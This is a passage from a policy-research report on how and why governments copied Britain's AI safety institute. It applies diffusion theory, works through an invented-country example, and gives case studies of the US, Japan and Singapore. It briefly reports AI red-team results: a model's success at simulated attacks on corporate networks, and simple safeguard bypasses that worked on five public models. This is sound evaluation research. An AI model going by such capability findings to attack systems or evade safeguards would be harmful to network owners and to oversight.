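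To check whether imitation fades faster than learning, Shipan and Volden reran the model with each influence measured two years earlier. The estimate for imitation fell again, by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

Yet the two studies use nearly the same quantity to measure different things. Gilardi measured emulation by the share of agencies that already existed, while Shipan and Volden measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under a rule. A ten-percentage-point increase in that population share raised a city's odds of adoption by 49%. In both studies, governments were more likely to adopt a policy when it was already common, but Gilardi attributes this to the policy's symbolic value, and Shipan and Volden attribute it to the evidence the policy had produced.

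Gilardi argues that a simple count of adopters can't show learning, because a government that learns gives more weight to some experiences than to others. This is true of careful learning, but Shipan and Volden point out that officials may treat wide adoption without repeal as a sign of success, and officials who reason this way will also respond to the count. Telling copying for function from copying for legitimacy therefore requires evidence of what officials knew, what they wanted and what they paid for. More data on who adopted and when wouldn't be enough.

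### Five tests for an AI safety institute

The tests below adapt these researchers' methods to a single government's decision to found an AI safety institute, though none of the researchers proposed them. They cover timing, stated reasons, the study of results, costly features and later resources. Evidence for one motive, legitimacy or function, is useful when a government with the other motive would be unlikely to produce it.

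The timing test draws on Tolbert and Zucker and on Finnemore. A researcher lists the dates when the government's need rose, such as after a serious AI-assisted attack or a warning from its security service, and the dates when other governments announced institutes. A decision that closely follows a rise in need suggests function, and one that follows only the foreign announcements suggests legitimacy. Drawing on Gilardi's results, the researcher can refine this test by accounting for what the country already has. If an existing agency could test models well, the need for testing doesn't explain a new institute with a familiar name.

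Deadlines can distort this test. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, whose legislature barred local smoking rules but gave localities three months to pass their own first. Localities passed 89 rules in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before. Concern about smoke is unlikely to have grown that much in three months. An approaching summit could produce a similar rush of institutes among governments that had long wanted one.

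A government's stated reasons for creating an institute are better evidence of its motives in internal documents than in public ones. A minister who wants prestige will talk about safety in public, and one who cares about safety may mention prestige to win over colleagues. Reasons are harder to fake in a cabinet paper or budget request, because other departments will attack its weak points. The researcher should check whether the document names a problem, explains how an institute would reduce it and compares the institute with cheaper options. A document that only lists the countries with institutes suggests copying for legitimacy.

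Even sincere reasons for creating an institute may come from abroad. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how people described smoking restrictions in American states, found that some descriptions in a state depended on how common the restrictions already were among the states it tended to follow. A ministry whose case for an institute closely matches Britain's may have borrowed the argument along with the institution. Reasons specific to the country, such as the failure of a particular chatbot in a local language, are stronger evidence that someone thought the matter through.

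The third test is whether officials studied the original's results before they decided. Studying its design counts for less, because anyone who wants a convincing copy has to do that. *Diffusion of Civil Service Reform* reports that American reformers took the basic principles and some of the wording of the Pendleton Act of 1883, which set up merit-based hiring in the federal government, from the people behind Britain's civil service reform. The shared wording is excellent evidence that the Americans copied, but almost no evidence of why they did.

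Das and Guha list evidence that can link one adopter to another, including borrowed templates, technical assistance, membership of professional networks and policymakers' own design decisions. To show learning, a researcher would also need a record of officials asking which British tests had found something, what had failed and what the work had cost. A change of plan in response to the answers would be the best evidence. A visit to London after a government had announced its institute is evidence of how it built the institute, but not of why it wanted one.

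The fourth test is whether a government pays for the expensive parts of an institute. If it funds specialist staff and secure computers, and not just a name and a launch event, it probably wants the testing done. Developers decide who gets access to unreleased models, so a fairer measure than whether a government got access is whether it asked and offered something in return, such as secure facilities and experts worth consulting.

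The last test is how much of its plan an institute carries out after the announcement. Das and Guha's study of public AI registers offers a way to measure this. Das and Guha separated information that a register never requested from information that it requested but officials left blank. Registers with longer forms were not necessarily more complete, and many had large gaps. For an institute, the equivalent measures would be the share of planned posts filled and the share of planned tests carried out, one and two years after launch.

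The resources an institute has later are the least reliable guide to why it was founded, because an institute with a serious purpose can lose its budget after an election and one founded for show can turn out to be useful. A shortfall is stronger evidence of the motive if the government planned it, for example by announcing an institute without funding it in the next budget.

### An invented government

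Suppose Arvenia, an imaginary country with no large AI company, announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. A researcher gets access to the government's files in the summer of 2026. She starts by giving even odds to function and legitimacy as the main motive.

For each test, she estimates how much more likely the evidence would be if the main motive were function rather than legitimacy. A ratio of 2 means twice as likely, and 0.5 means half as likely. These estimates are judgements, and another researcher might choose different ones.

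| Test | What the record shows | Ratio | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing against need | AI-assisted attacks on hospitals began in late 2023, but the government acted only two weeks before a summit | 0.5 | Legitimacy |
| Stated reasons | The minister's speech was about joining the leading nations; six of the eight pages in the cabinet paper were about hospitals | 2 | Function |
| Study of results | Officials visited London and asked about pay and legal form; the file contains no British test results | 0.5 | Legitimacy |
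| Costly features | The first budget paid for 25 engineers at high salaries; the ministry asked three developers for access, and one agreed | 4 | Function |
| Later resources | After eighteen months, nine engineers were at work and the finance ministry had frozen the other posts | 0.75 | Legitimacy, slightly |

Multiplying the ratios gives 1.5, which means odds of three to two in favour of function. That is a probability of 60%, only slightly above the 50% she started with. The result is also fragile, because if she had thought the budget only twice as likely under function, instead of four times, the odds would have been four to three in favour of legitimacy.

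Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the motive is known. In Arvenia, the security agency wrote both the cabinet paper and the budget request. Both may reflect what the agency wanted, in which case multiplying them counts one opinion twice.

The conflict between the tests is more informative than the total. The evidence for legitimacy is mainly about when the government acted, while most of the evidence for function is about what it built. Probably, security officials wanted help with the hospital attacks, and the minister agreed once a summit made the idea attractive. The visit to London fits this explanation too, since officials who had already decided what they needed would mostly have had practical questions.

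A single letter could change the verdict if it showed that the security agency had asked for an institute in early 2024 and the finance ministry had refused. The delay would then no longer suggest indifference to the hospitals, so the timing ratio would rise to about 1 and the odds to three to one in favour of function. Outsiders rarely see such letters until years later, so for recent decisions they may have to rely on budgets, job advertisements and the memories of people involved.

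### Few cases and shared shocks

The studies of regulators and smoking rules had far more data than is available on AI safety institutes. Shipan and Volden's combined model used 32,810 observations, one for each combination of city, type of rule and year in which the city could still adopt the rule. Gilardi had 77 foundings, and even that was not many for a model with fifteen explanatory terms. There are only eight working national AI safety institutes besides Britain's, or thirteen cases if every disputed one counts.

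With eight cases, Tolbert and Zucker's method would compare perhaps four early adopters with four late ones, and a disagreement about one founding date could reverse the result. The cases also aren't fully independent, since officials from several of these governments met at the same summits. The period is too short for some tests as well. Shipan and Volden could see imitation fade because they had 25 years of data, whereas AI safety institutes have existed for about three years.

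Common shocks are harder to deal with than small numbers. Gilardi uses the term "spurious diffusion" for the similarity that arises when governments respond separately to the same pressure. If three governments announced institutes in the months after the British tests of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, a researcher could not tell from the dates alone whether they had copied one another or had each responded to the same alarming reports.

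Antismoking policy offers a well-documented example of an outside signal. McCann, Shipan and Volden found that between 1975 and 2000, hearings and bills in the US Congress encouraged states to act on smoking, even when Congress passed no law. *Smoke Signals* (2012), the conference version of the study, adds that this happened only in states with professional legislatures, strong policy advocates or high economic stakes.

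That condition matters to the study of AI safety institutes. The states' experience suggests that a shared shock can affect governments unequally, so differences in their response need not come from copying. Mythos could have prompted action only in governments with skilled officials or vocal researchers, and these are also the governments most likely to be in contact with the British institute.

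Shipan and Volden dealt with shared shocks partly by including a separate term for each year in their model, which absorbs anything that affected all cities that year. This method would fail for the institutes because, with eight foundings over three years, the yearly terms would leave hardly any variation to explain. A researcher has to examine how officials made each decision instead. If officials reacted to a shock on their own, their files should show them discussing several responses, such as a new law, more money for the police or a grant to universities. If they copied, the files are more likely to begin with the institute as the answer.

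A list of adopters can mislead because it leaves out the governments that founded no institute. Even if every adopter had sent a minister to the Bletchley summit, concluding that attendance spread the idea would require a comparison with the governments that attended but founded no institute. If most attendees founded none, the summit can't have been enough by itself. Shipan and Volden avoided this problem by including cities that never passed a rule.

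It isn't obvious which governments to compare. Including every state in the world would mostly show that richer states found more institutes, since a country with a tiny civil service and no AI specialists is unlikely to open one. A better comparison would pair governments with similar resources and exposure to AI, where one founded an institute and the other did not. Italy is a natural candidate for a non-adopter because it signed the Seoul Statement of Intent in 2024 but has not founded an institute. However, a decision not to act leaves fewer documents, and a government that considered an institute and dropped the idea may never have said so.

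### Is the distinction worth making?

Oliver James and Martin Lodge argued in 2003 that policy transfer is hard to distinguish from ordinary policy-making. Competent officials look for options before they choose one, and some options come from abroad. If transfer means only this, calling a decision "transfer" does not help explain it.

James and Lodge's objection weakens some evidence that researchers like to cite. Almost any ministry considering an AI safety institute after 2023 would have mentioned Britain's, whatever its motive, so the mention is nearly useless as evidence. But transfer can still explain something if the foreign example changed the outcome. A researcher would have to show that officials favoured a different response until they saw the British institute, or that they dropped part of their plan after learning what had gone wrong in London. If the files show no such effect,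 James and Lodge are right that "policy-making" is an adequate description.

Another difficulty is that governments have several motives at once. Arvenia's security agency wanted tests and its minister wanted recognition, and neither could have founded the institute alone, so it would be a mistake to look for one real motive. Two questions are more precise: would the government still have founded the institute if no other country had noticed it, and would it have done so if the institute could never test anything? If the answer to both is no, both motives were necessary.

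Mixed motives are less of a problem when a study covers many governments. Gilardi could estimate how much each influence changed the chance of a government founding an agency without sorting the agencies into sincere and symbolic ones. The political scientist Kathleen McNamara had argued that governments made their central banks independent more for the symbolic rewards than to keep inflation low. Gilardi accepted that symbols mattered for regulators too, but he refused to treat the functional reasons as a fiction.

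The most difficult objection is that legitimacy can itself be useful. Recognition by other governments may bring an institute a seat in talks on standards, shared testing tools, or a partner's warning about a dangerous weakness before the public hears of it. A small country might reasonably pay for an institute to get these things, even if its own engineers never find a flaw that Britain's would have missed. Calling that decision symbolic would wrongly suggest that the country only wanted prestige.

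The regulators Gilardi studied show that the two motives can be hard to tell apart. Part of their function was to convince investors that the rules would stay the same, so earning the trust of an outside audience was part of their job. Investors had a reason to check, because they stood to lose money if ministers could still interfere. An AI safety institute's audiences may have less reason, since a foreign diplomat who meets its director loses nothing if the institute has no engineers.

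Recognition therefore serves the institute's function when it brings in something that helps with testing and the government uses it. If Arvenia joined the Network to get testing tools, its engineers should have installed them and reported what they found. If it wanted warnings about dangerous weaknesses, someone in Arvenia should have had the job of acting on them. A government that wanted only a voice in negotiations could send diplomats and leave the tools unused. The influence it gained might be worth the money, but its public would know no more about the safety of the models than before.

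## How did the British model reach other governments?

Officials abroad learned about the British institute through summits, the Network, bilateral agreements, free software, visiting staff and published descriptions. A minister can come home from a summit with a name and a reason for having an institute, but learning to test a model takes at least a manual and more often a colleague who has done it before. Because officials learn different things through different channels, the channel gives some idea of which mechanism was at work, even where the officials' files are closed.

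### The promises made at Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak's government presented the institute from its first day as something other countries would use. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government press release of 2 November 2023, describes the institute as a "global hub" and quotes Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, calling it an "international standard bearer". The foreign reactions it includes vary widely in warmth. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, said Britain's institute would work "in lockstep" with her own country's. Singapore's minister agreed that governments should develop the ability to test frontier AI. The German government said it was "interestedly taking notice".

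The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and exchanging information with other governments, companies and the public. The institute would have no regulatory powers and would not certify any system as safe. The paper also gives reasons for public testing that would hold in almost any country. Developers' own tests followed no common standard, outsiders couldn't verify the results, and only a government could test for threats to national security, because the testers needed very sensitive knowledge. An official elsewhere could have copied both the design and the justification from this paper. The UK government had therefore begun theorisation, which means turning one country's practice into a general model, before any think tank took it up.

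Other governments agreed to something much vaguer at Bletchley. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which mentions "relevant public sector capability" and a network of scientific research, but no institutes. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met ten technology companies. According to the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own testing capacity. They would also explore secondments and work towards shared methods, and Britain promised that its institute would help other countries develop their own capability. A government could have carried out its part of these plans by funding a university instead of creating an institute.

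Yet the countries in the smaller group are largely the ones that later opened institutes. Britain's nine national partners that day were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and all but Italy have since opened one. Of the eighteen countries that attended only the wider summit, none has what observers agree is a working institute, though China and India have disputed ones.

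The match is weaker evidence for the summit's influence than it looks. The nine partners were rich democracies, most of them with strong AI research, so they were the most likely to found an institute whether or not they went to Bletchley. Raimondo was already referring to an American institute on the day they met, so that meeting can't have produced it. But the figures count against the idea that attending the summit was enough on its own.

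The same ten countries and the EU met again in Seoul on 21 May 2024 and this time mentioned institutes by name. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) commends "the collective work to create or expand" public or government-backed institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes", and declares a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". It lists most of the practical steps, such as sharing information about models or building tests together, as things that cooperation "may include".

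The summit's main text is no stricter. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A country that already had a research programme did not need to create anything new, and the mention of supervisory bodies could also cover the EU AI Office. British publicity made the agreement sound firmer. At the time, UKTIN, a British telecoms innovation network, carried a notice saying the agreement had "committed nations to work together" to launch a network of bodies similar to Britain's.

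Diffusion researchers would not call this coercion, because nobody attached a penalty, a reward or a deadline to the promise. DiMaggio and Powell define coercive pressure more broadly, to include the expectations of others. A public signature can create such an expectation, since an opposition politician or a journalist can ask a minister where the institute is. Few ministers appear to have felt much discomfort, however. Australia took eighteen months after Seoul to announce an institute, and Germany took two years. Italy still has none, and there is no public sign that it has faced any consequences.

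The Seoul texts fit emulation of a norm better than coercion. They described what respected states were doing, under a common name, and each government could decide when to join. The late decisions in Australia and Germany are consistent with emulation, but also with those governments having waited for better evidence.

### The Network and its guidance

The Network began work in November 2024, when its members met in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy were not members, although they had signed the Seoul statement. Kenya was a member but had not signed it.

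Lacking an institute can't explain why some governments were left out of the Network, because Australia joined a year before its government announced one. Kenya's membership fits an aim from Bletchley, where participants said they would look to support testing in developing countries. Because governments could join without an institute, the Network was more likely to influence how institutes worked than to get a government to found one.

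Joint testing is one way to do that. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, which tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, and the members presented it in San Francisco. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. Teams that test a model together have to agree on what to ask it and how to score the answers. Engineers who settle such questions with foreign colleagues are forming the shared professional standards that DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressure, whether or not their ministers intended this.

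Members of the Network met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the Network took its present name there and that Britain became its coordinator. Two months later the British institute, AISI, set out eight points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For instance, testers should decide what a test is for before they run it and report enough for others to repeat it. One point concerns languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in English may fail elsewhere. Members had not agreed on how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, or on what to test first when money is short.

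These ideas came from the American institute as well as the coordinator. The American institute had hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, wrote that the consensus reflected many of the institute's own efforts. NIST added that the institute would keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the Network.

In April 2026 Britain promised to turn the points into proper guidance. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at a London defence think tank, Kendall (2026) said the government would publish best practice on evaluating models at the Network's meeting in July. The document appeared on time, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that the members had completed it as they met in Seoul. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*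 (2026), a page dated 24 July, adds that Australia's institute contributed.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the practical details of testing. For example, testers often adjust their prompts until a model performs as well as it can. If they then report its score on the same questions, the result may reflect prompts that happen to suit those questions. The guidance therefore tells testers to divide the questions into three sets: two to five questions for trying things out by hand, roughly 70–80% of the total for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20–30%, kept unused until the end, for the final score. It describes these shares as a rule of thumb. It also tells testers who use one AI model to mark another's answers to check a sample against human judgement.

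A new institute could use this advice at once, but it covers only part of the job. The document is for outside testers who run existing tests and have a computer mark the answers. It doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting the results or trying to break a model's safeguards, and it gives little help with testing AI agents. The British institute's best-known work, on the anthrax recipe and the attack on a simulated corporate network, is in those areas. Members say they will turn to agents next.

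The guidance is also less British than the promise suggested. It builds mainly on American guidance from NIST. The software it names is the British Inspect and the Singaporean Moonshot. It refers readers to a Singaporean starter kit, the British institute's advice on drawing out a model's abilities, and a joint British and American paper on reading test records.

Other members also published papers on the questions left open in San Diego. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the applications people actually use. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out what testers should disclose, and France's institute wrote about testing on a small budget. By 2026, methods were spreading from several institutes, so a similarity between two of them was no longer good evidence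 that one had copied Britain.

### Agreements, software and people

Britain also dealt with other governments individually. Its April 2024 agreement with the United States provides for joint tests, shared access to models and the transfer of expert staff, according to AISI. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Government's trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors in San Francisco* announced a collaboration with Canada in May, on the eve of the Seoul summit. It also quotes Donelan as saying that a new office in California would let other countries "tap into our expertise".

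Neither the American nor the Canadian agreement can have given its partner the idea of an institute, because the American government had announced its own five months before it signed, and the Canadian government had already promised one in April. Both agreements may still have affected what the partners built. Singapore's government, by contrast, agreed to work with the British institute on tests in November 2023, six months before it named an institute of its own. Its officials therefore had a chance to see how the British worked before they gave an existing centre the new title. That would be consistent with learning, but nothing public shows what they concluded from the British work.

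Inspect can spread British testing methods to other countries without any agreement. It is ready-made software that sends questions to a model, handles errors, marks the answers and keeps a record, so testers don't have to write the code for this themselves. It also comes with many public tests. AISI, the British institute, explains that it gives the software away so that other researchers can build on it. An engineer in another country can download it and run British-style tests the same day, without ministerial approval.

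People who use the same tool, such as Inspect, tend to divide up a test in the same way and keep the same records, which makes their results easier to compare. This is a very mild form of normative pressure. It does little to explain why governments set up institutes, because a university or a company can use Inspect just as well. Inspect might even make an institute less necessary, since an existing agency could start testing with it at little cost.

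Research money could have a similar effect. The British institute was putting more than £15 million into grants for work on AI risks around the world, and researchers who win a grant have good reason to study the questions their funder cares about. If another government later hires them, they bring those questions with them.

Staff who move between institutes can pass on the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as how to tell whether a model can't do a task or just hasn't been prompted properly. Governments raised the idea of secondments at Bletchley, and Britain's agreement with the United States provides for transfers of experts. Institutes rarely publish how many people have moved, and job histories on personal web pages may be better evidence of these moves than the Bletchley text or the agreement.

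### How outsiders describe the model

Think tanks can write general descriptions of the institutes, as Araujo and colleagues did, but they can also bring officials together with the people who run one. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, of the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, helped organise the trip. She was therefore describing a process she had taken part in when she told the New York Times, in the report that The Indian Express carried, that the British institute had become a template for others.

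Descriptions of the British institute seem to have changed. Those from 2024 emphasize its mandate and lack of regulatory powers, while two from 2026 begin with its resources. *AI oversight*, a September opinion piece in Mint, recommends the institute to American technology executives who were asking for a watchdog, and begins with its budget of about £66 million a year, against $10 million for its American counterpart. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and America, begins with the institute's access to an AI model that no other body outside the United States had received. Two pieces are a small sample, but if the change is general, officials who read about the British model now will get a better idea of the resources it needs than those who read about it in 2024.

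### Did the Mythos test give governments something to learn from?

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public for fear that it would find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The British institute published its own findings six days later.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second simulated the 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete control. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

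The institute cautioned that the result applied to small, weakly defended systems, and that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. Its testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending that network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves computers that control industrial machinery, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3.

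This was much better material to learn from than the early adopters had. The British institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul statement, when the United States, Japan and Canada had already announced institutes. Those results covered five models that were already public, and the most striking finding was that basic attempts to get round their safeguards worked on all five. The Mythos test addressed a more pressing question, because a developer that calls its own model too dangerous to release may be right or may be advertising. The institute, a public body with nothing to sell, checked the claim within a week, in time for others to act on the result.

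Kendall told reporters that ministers abroad were interested in the institute's lessons. In a speech about making Britain an "indispensable partner", she also said that people across the world had reported and praised the analysis. Sandle wrote for Reuters that Britain would work with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. France and Canada already had institutes, so they would have used any lessons they took to improve them.

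The dates also limit how much the test can explain. Of the eight countries besides Britain with a working institute, seven had announced theirs before April 2026. Only Germany, which decided in June, could have founded one because of the test result. Even there, the effect of the result is hard to separate from the alarm that Anthropic had caused about the model before the British institute published anything.

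It is also unclear whether founding an institute was the right lesson to draw. The test showed that skilled people with access to a model can find out something important about it, but not that finding this out made anyone safer. The institute's advice to organisations was mostly ordinary good practice, such as installing security updates and controlling who can log in. Access to models was scarce, and opening an institute doesn't secure it. The main findings were free to read, so a finance ministry that looked only at costs and results could have concluded that its country should keep reading British reports and spend the money on defending hospitals.

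There are two good replies to that finance ministry. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so foreign readers don't see all of it. Britain's own access may not last either, as the White House's reported request in September showed. A government that founded an institute for these reasons would have learned partly from the weaknesses of the British case. One that founded an institute because the British had just succeeded would be closer to Weyland's officials, who read too much into an early success.

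That second kind of reasoning is a real risk, because the findings were repeated without their qualifications. According to CEPA, the institute warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". In April, however, the institute had claimed success only against weakly defended office networks, and the model had failed the one simulation that involved industrial machinery.

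## Why did the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea follow so quickly?

The first five national governments to follow Britain announced their institutes between November 2023 and May 2024. The British institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024, so none of the five had more than a week or two to study them before deciding. Unless Britain had shown them unpublished findings, they could judge the institute only by its design, staff and promises. Whether officials studied the original's results is one of the five tests for whether a government copied it for its function or for legitimacy, but that test is of little use here. The verdicts below therefore depend on timing, stated reasons, willingness to pay for expensive features, and what each institute did in its first year or so. They are inferences from public documents, because most of the governments' internal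 files are closed.

### The United States

Sunak set out his government's plans on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Six days later, on the first day of the Bletchley summit, the American government announced its own AI safety institute. The National's *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI in the public interest* (2023) described this as "imitating" Sunak's move.

Others saw rivalry. When Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI in London as the summit opened, some British executives and lawmakers suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak, according to The Star's *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023). Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the summit that countries had to work together on global problems but that "we will compete as nations".

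Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) gives a third account. A British official told the agency that the Americans had informed Britain of their plan months earlier, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. The official had an obvious reason to play down any tension, but six days is very little time to plan a new unit in a federal agency. If the account is right, it isn't clear which government took the name from the other. The Americans could still have borrowed the idea earlier in the year, because Britain had had a taskforce on advanced models since April.

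American officials also had their own reasons to create an institute. In July 2023 Raimondo had helped to secure voluntary safety commitments from leading American developers, and the government could use people able to check whether the companies kept them. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The new institute would support the duties that the order gave the commerce department, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Most of the leading developers were American, so American officials would have faced the question of how to test the developers' models even without Sunak's summit.

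The American institute's design also looks domestic. The government put it inside NIST, its standards agency, which already had a framework for managing AI risks. Under the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), the institute would put that framework into practice through guidelines, benchmarks and its own evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as discrimination by algorithms and watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated. Britain's institute concentrated on the gravest risks, so a simple copy of it would probably not have covered watermarking.

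But NIST's experience counts against the functional explanation in one respect. The agency had the framework and a working group on generative AI, which NIST (2023) praised at a workshop that November, so it could have carried out its new duties through an ordinary programme. The executive order explains the work, but not why the government gave it the same title as Britain's institute and announced it during Britain's summit.

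The US institute's funding also suggests that the government wanted it mainly as a symbol. Congress provided $10 million for 2024/25 and could change the sum every year. But the Centre for Future Generations found that within 74 days of being set up, the institute had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in the field, as head of AI safety. The government wouldn't have needed him if it had wanted an institute in name only.

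The most likely explanation is that these countries responded in parallel to a shared problem, and the evidence for this is moderately strong. The role of rivalry is harder to judge, because if the two governments had agreed on the date, as the British official claimed, it would have looked to a journalist much like an attempt by one to upstage the other.

### Japan

Japan had its own programme on AI safety before Bletchley. It used its 2023 presidency of the G7 to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct that October and a broader policy framework in December. Also in December, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced that Japan would set up an institute. The institute opened on 14 February 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) lists both the Hiroshima process and the British summit as preceding its founding.

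A code of conduct gives a government a practical reason to want testers, because someone has to work out how to check whether companies follow it. The economy ministry, METI, gave a different reason when the institute opened, writing in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the government was responding to "growing international interests about the AI safety". It did not mention any incident in Japan or any gap left by existing agencies. It listed three main duties: research on standards for safety evaluation, study of evaluation methods, and collaboration with similar institutes such as the American and British ones. It marked the list "provisional", which suggests that the government was more certain about wanting an institute than about what the institute would do.

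By June 2024 the limits of Japan's institute were clearer. It would carry out surveys, examine evaluation methods, help create standards and collect information from industry and universities, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). The same presentation states that "AISI is not an R&D organization". The institute's founders meant to set its scope flexibly "while considering global trends". Japan left basic research to existing research bodies. Such research was one of the British institute's three founding functions, and it needs the most expensive kind of staff.

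Japanese officials studied a foreign model closely, but much of what they studied was American. In January 2024, before Japan's institute opened, they began comparing the terms and concepts in Japan's AI guidelines for business with those in NIST's risk framework. The Japanese institute later translated the framework and published a survey of American AI policy that covered NIST and the American institute within it. This work concerned how the Americans organised their standards. There is no sign that officials asked what anyone's tests had found, although little was available to read in early 2024. Japan combined a British type of institute with American standards and a Japanese host agency, which the policy transfer literature calls "combination".

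The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) gives the clearest account of the result. Ten ministries and agencies and five related organisations founded the institute together, and by January 2025 it had about 30 staff, including part-timers. The institute reported that it was short of specialists, partly because of restrictions on how the state can treat civil servants, and that it was slow to adapt because its parent bodies had different rules for handling information. Meyer and Rowan would expect an institute that existed mainly for display to hide such problems, so this openness is modest evidence against decoupling.

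In September 2024 Japan's institute published one guide to what a safety evaluation should cover and another to red-teaming. The guides help companies test their own systems, but they do not give the Japanese government independent evidence about a particular model. Britain's main argument for having an institute was that it would provide such evidence.

The best explanation for Japan's decision is norm emulation, meaning that Japan wanted to be among the respected governments that were setting up these institutes. This explanation warrants only moderate confidence, because Kishida's government had just spent a year shaping international rules on AI and may have wanted an institute so that it could continue. That motive would be competition for influence, and METI's announcement would fit it equally well.

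### Singapore

On 22 May 2024, the day after it joined the Seoul Statement of Intent, the Singaporean government made an existing research centre its AI safety institute rather than creating a new organisation. Nanyang Technological University, which hosts the centre, reported the designation in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts relabelling of this kind, but a government might also do it simply to save money. One way to choose between these explanations is to look at what the centre could already do. The government launched it on 1 June 2022 alongside A.I. Verify, a project on AI standards and governance, according to *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) by IMDA, the government agency for digital technology and media. A S$50 million grant began in October 2022. Both dates fall before the release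 of ChatGPT, so nobody can have designed the centre with the British institute in mind.

The Digital Trust Centre's expertise only partly matched its new title of AI safety institute. The centre lists four research areas: analysing sensitive data without exposing it, judging whether digital products are trustworthy, secure computing, and digital identity. The second includes the fairness of AI systems and comes close to what a safety institute does. The other three are mostly about privacy and security. Some of the relevant expertise was at IMDA and in the A.I. Verify project. The Centre for Future Generations noted that by September 2024 Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, while several other institutes were still setting up.

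A second way to test whether the new title was for show is to look for changes after the relabelling. If it had been, the centre's researchers would have carried on much as before, but by February 2025 IMDA (2025) could announce a joint testing report with Japan, the results of a red-teaming challenge and a pilot scheme for testing AI applications. The Singapore AI Safety Institute now tests whether safety measures hold up in several languages and studies how people become emotionally dependent on AI systems. Neither subject comes from the British institute's original list of grave risks, and Singapore, as a multilingual country, has an obvious reason of its own to test safety measures in several languages.

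The costly-features test is less favourable. Both the centre and the institute still say the 2022 grant funds the centre, and there is no public sign that the title brought extra money. One would expect this from either a thrifty government or one that wanted recognition cheaply.

Economical use of existing skill explains why Singapore used a body it already had, and the wish for recognition explains why it renamed that body the day after the Seoul meeting. The audience for the name was mostly abroad, where a recognised counterpart makes cooperation simpler. A later agreement with Britain names the Digital Trust Centre and the British institute as the two countries' designated institutes and covers research, standards, exchange of knowledge and testing, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. This is the firmest of the five verdicts, because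 evidence that predates the British institute supports the first explanation and the timing of the new name supports the second.

### Canada

The Canadian government promised C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, about six weeks before the Seoul summit. It launched the institute on 12 November, eight days before the Network's first meeting.

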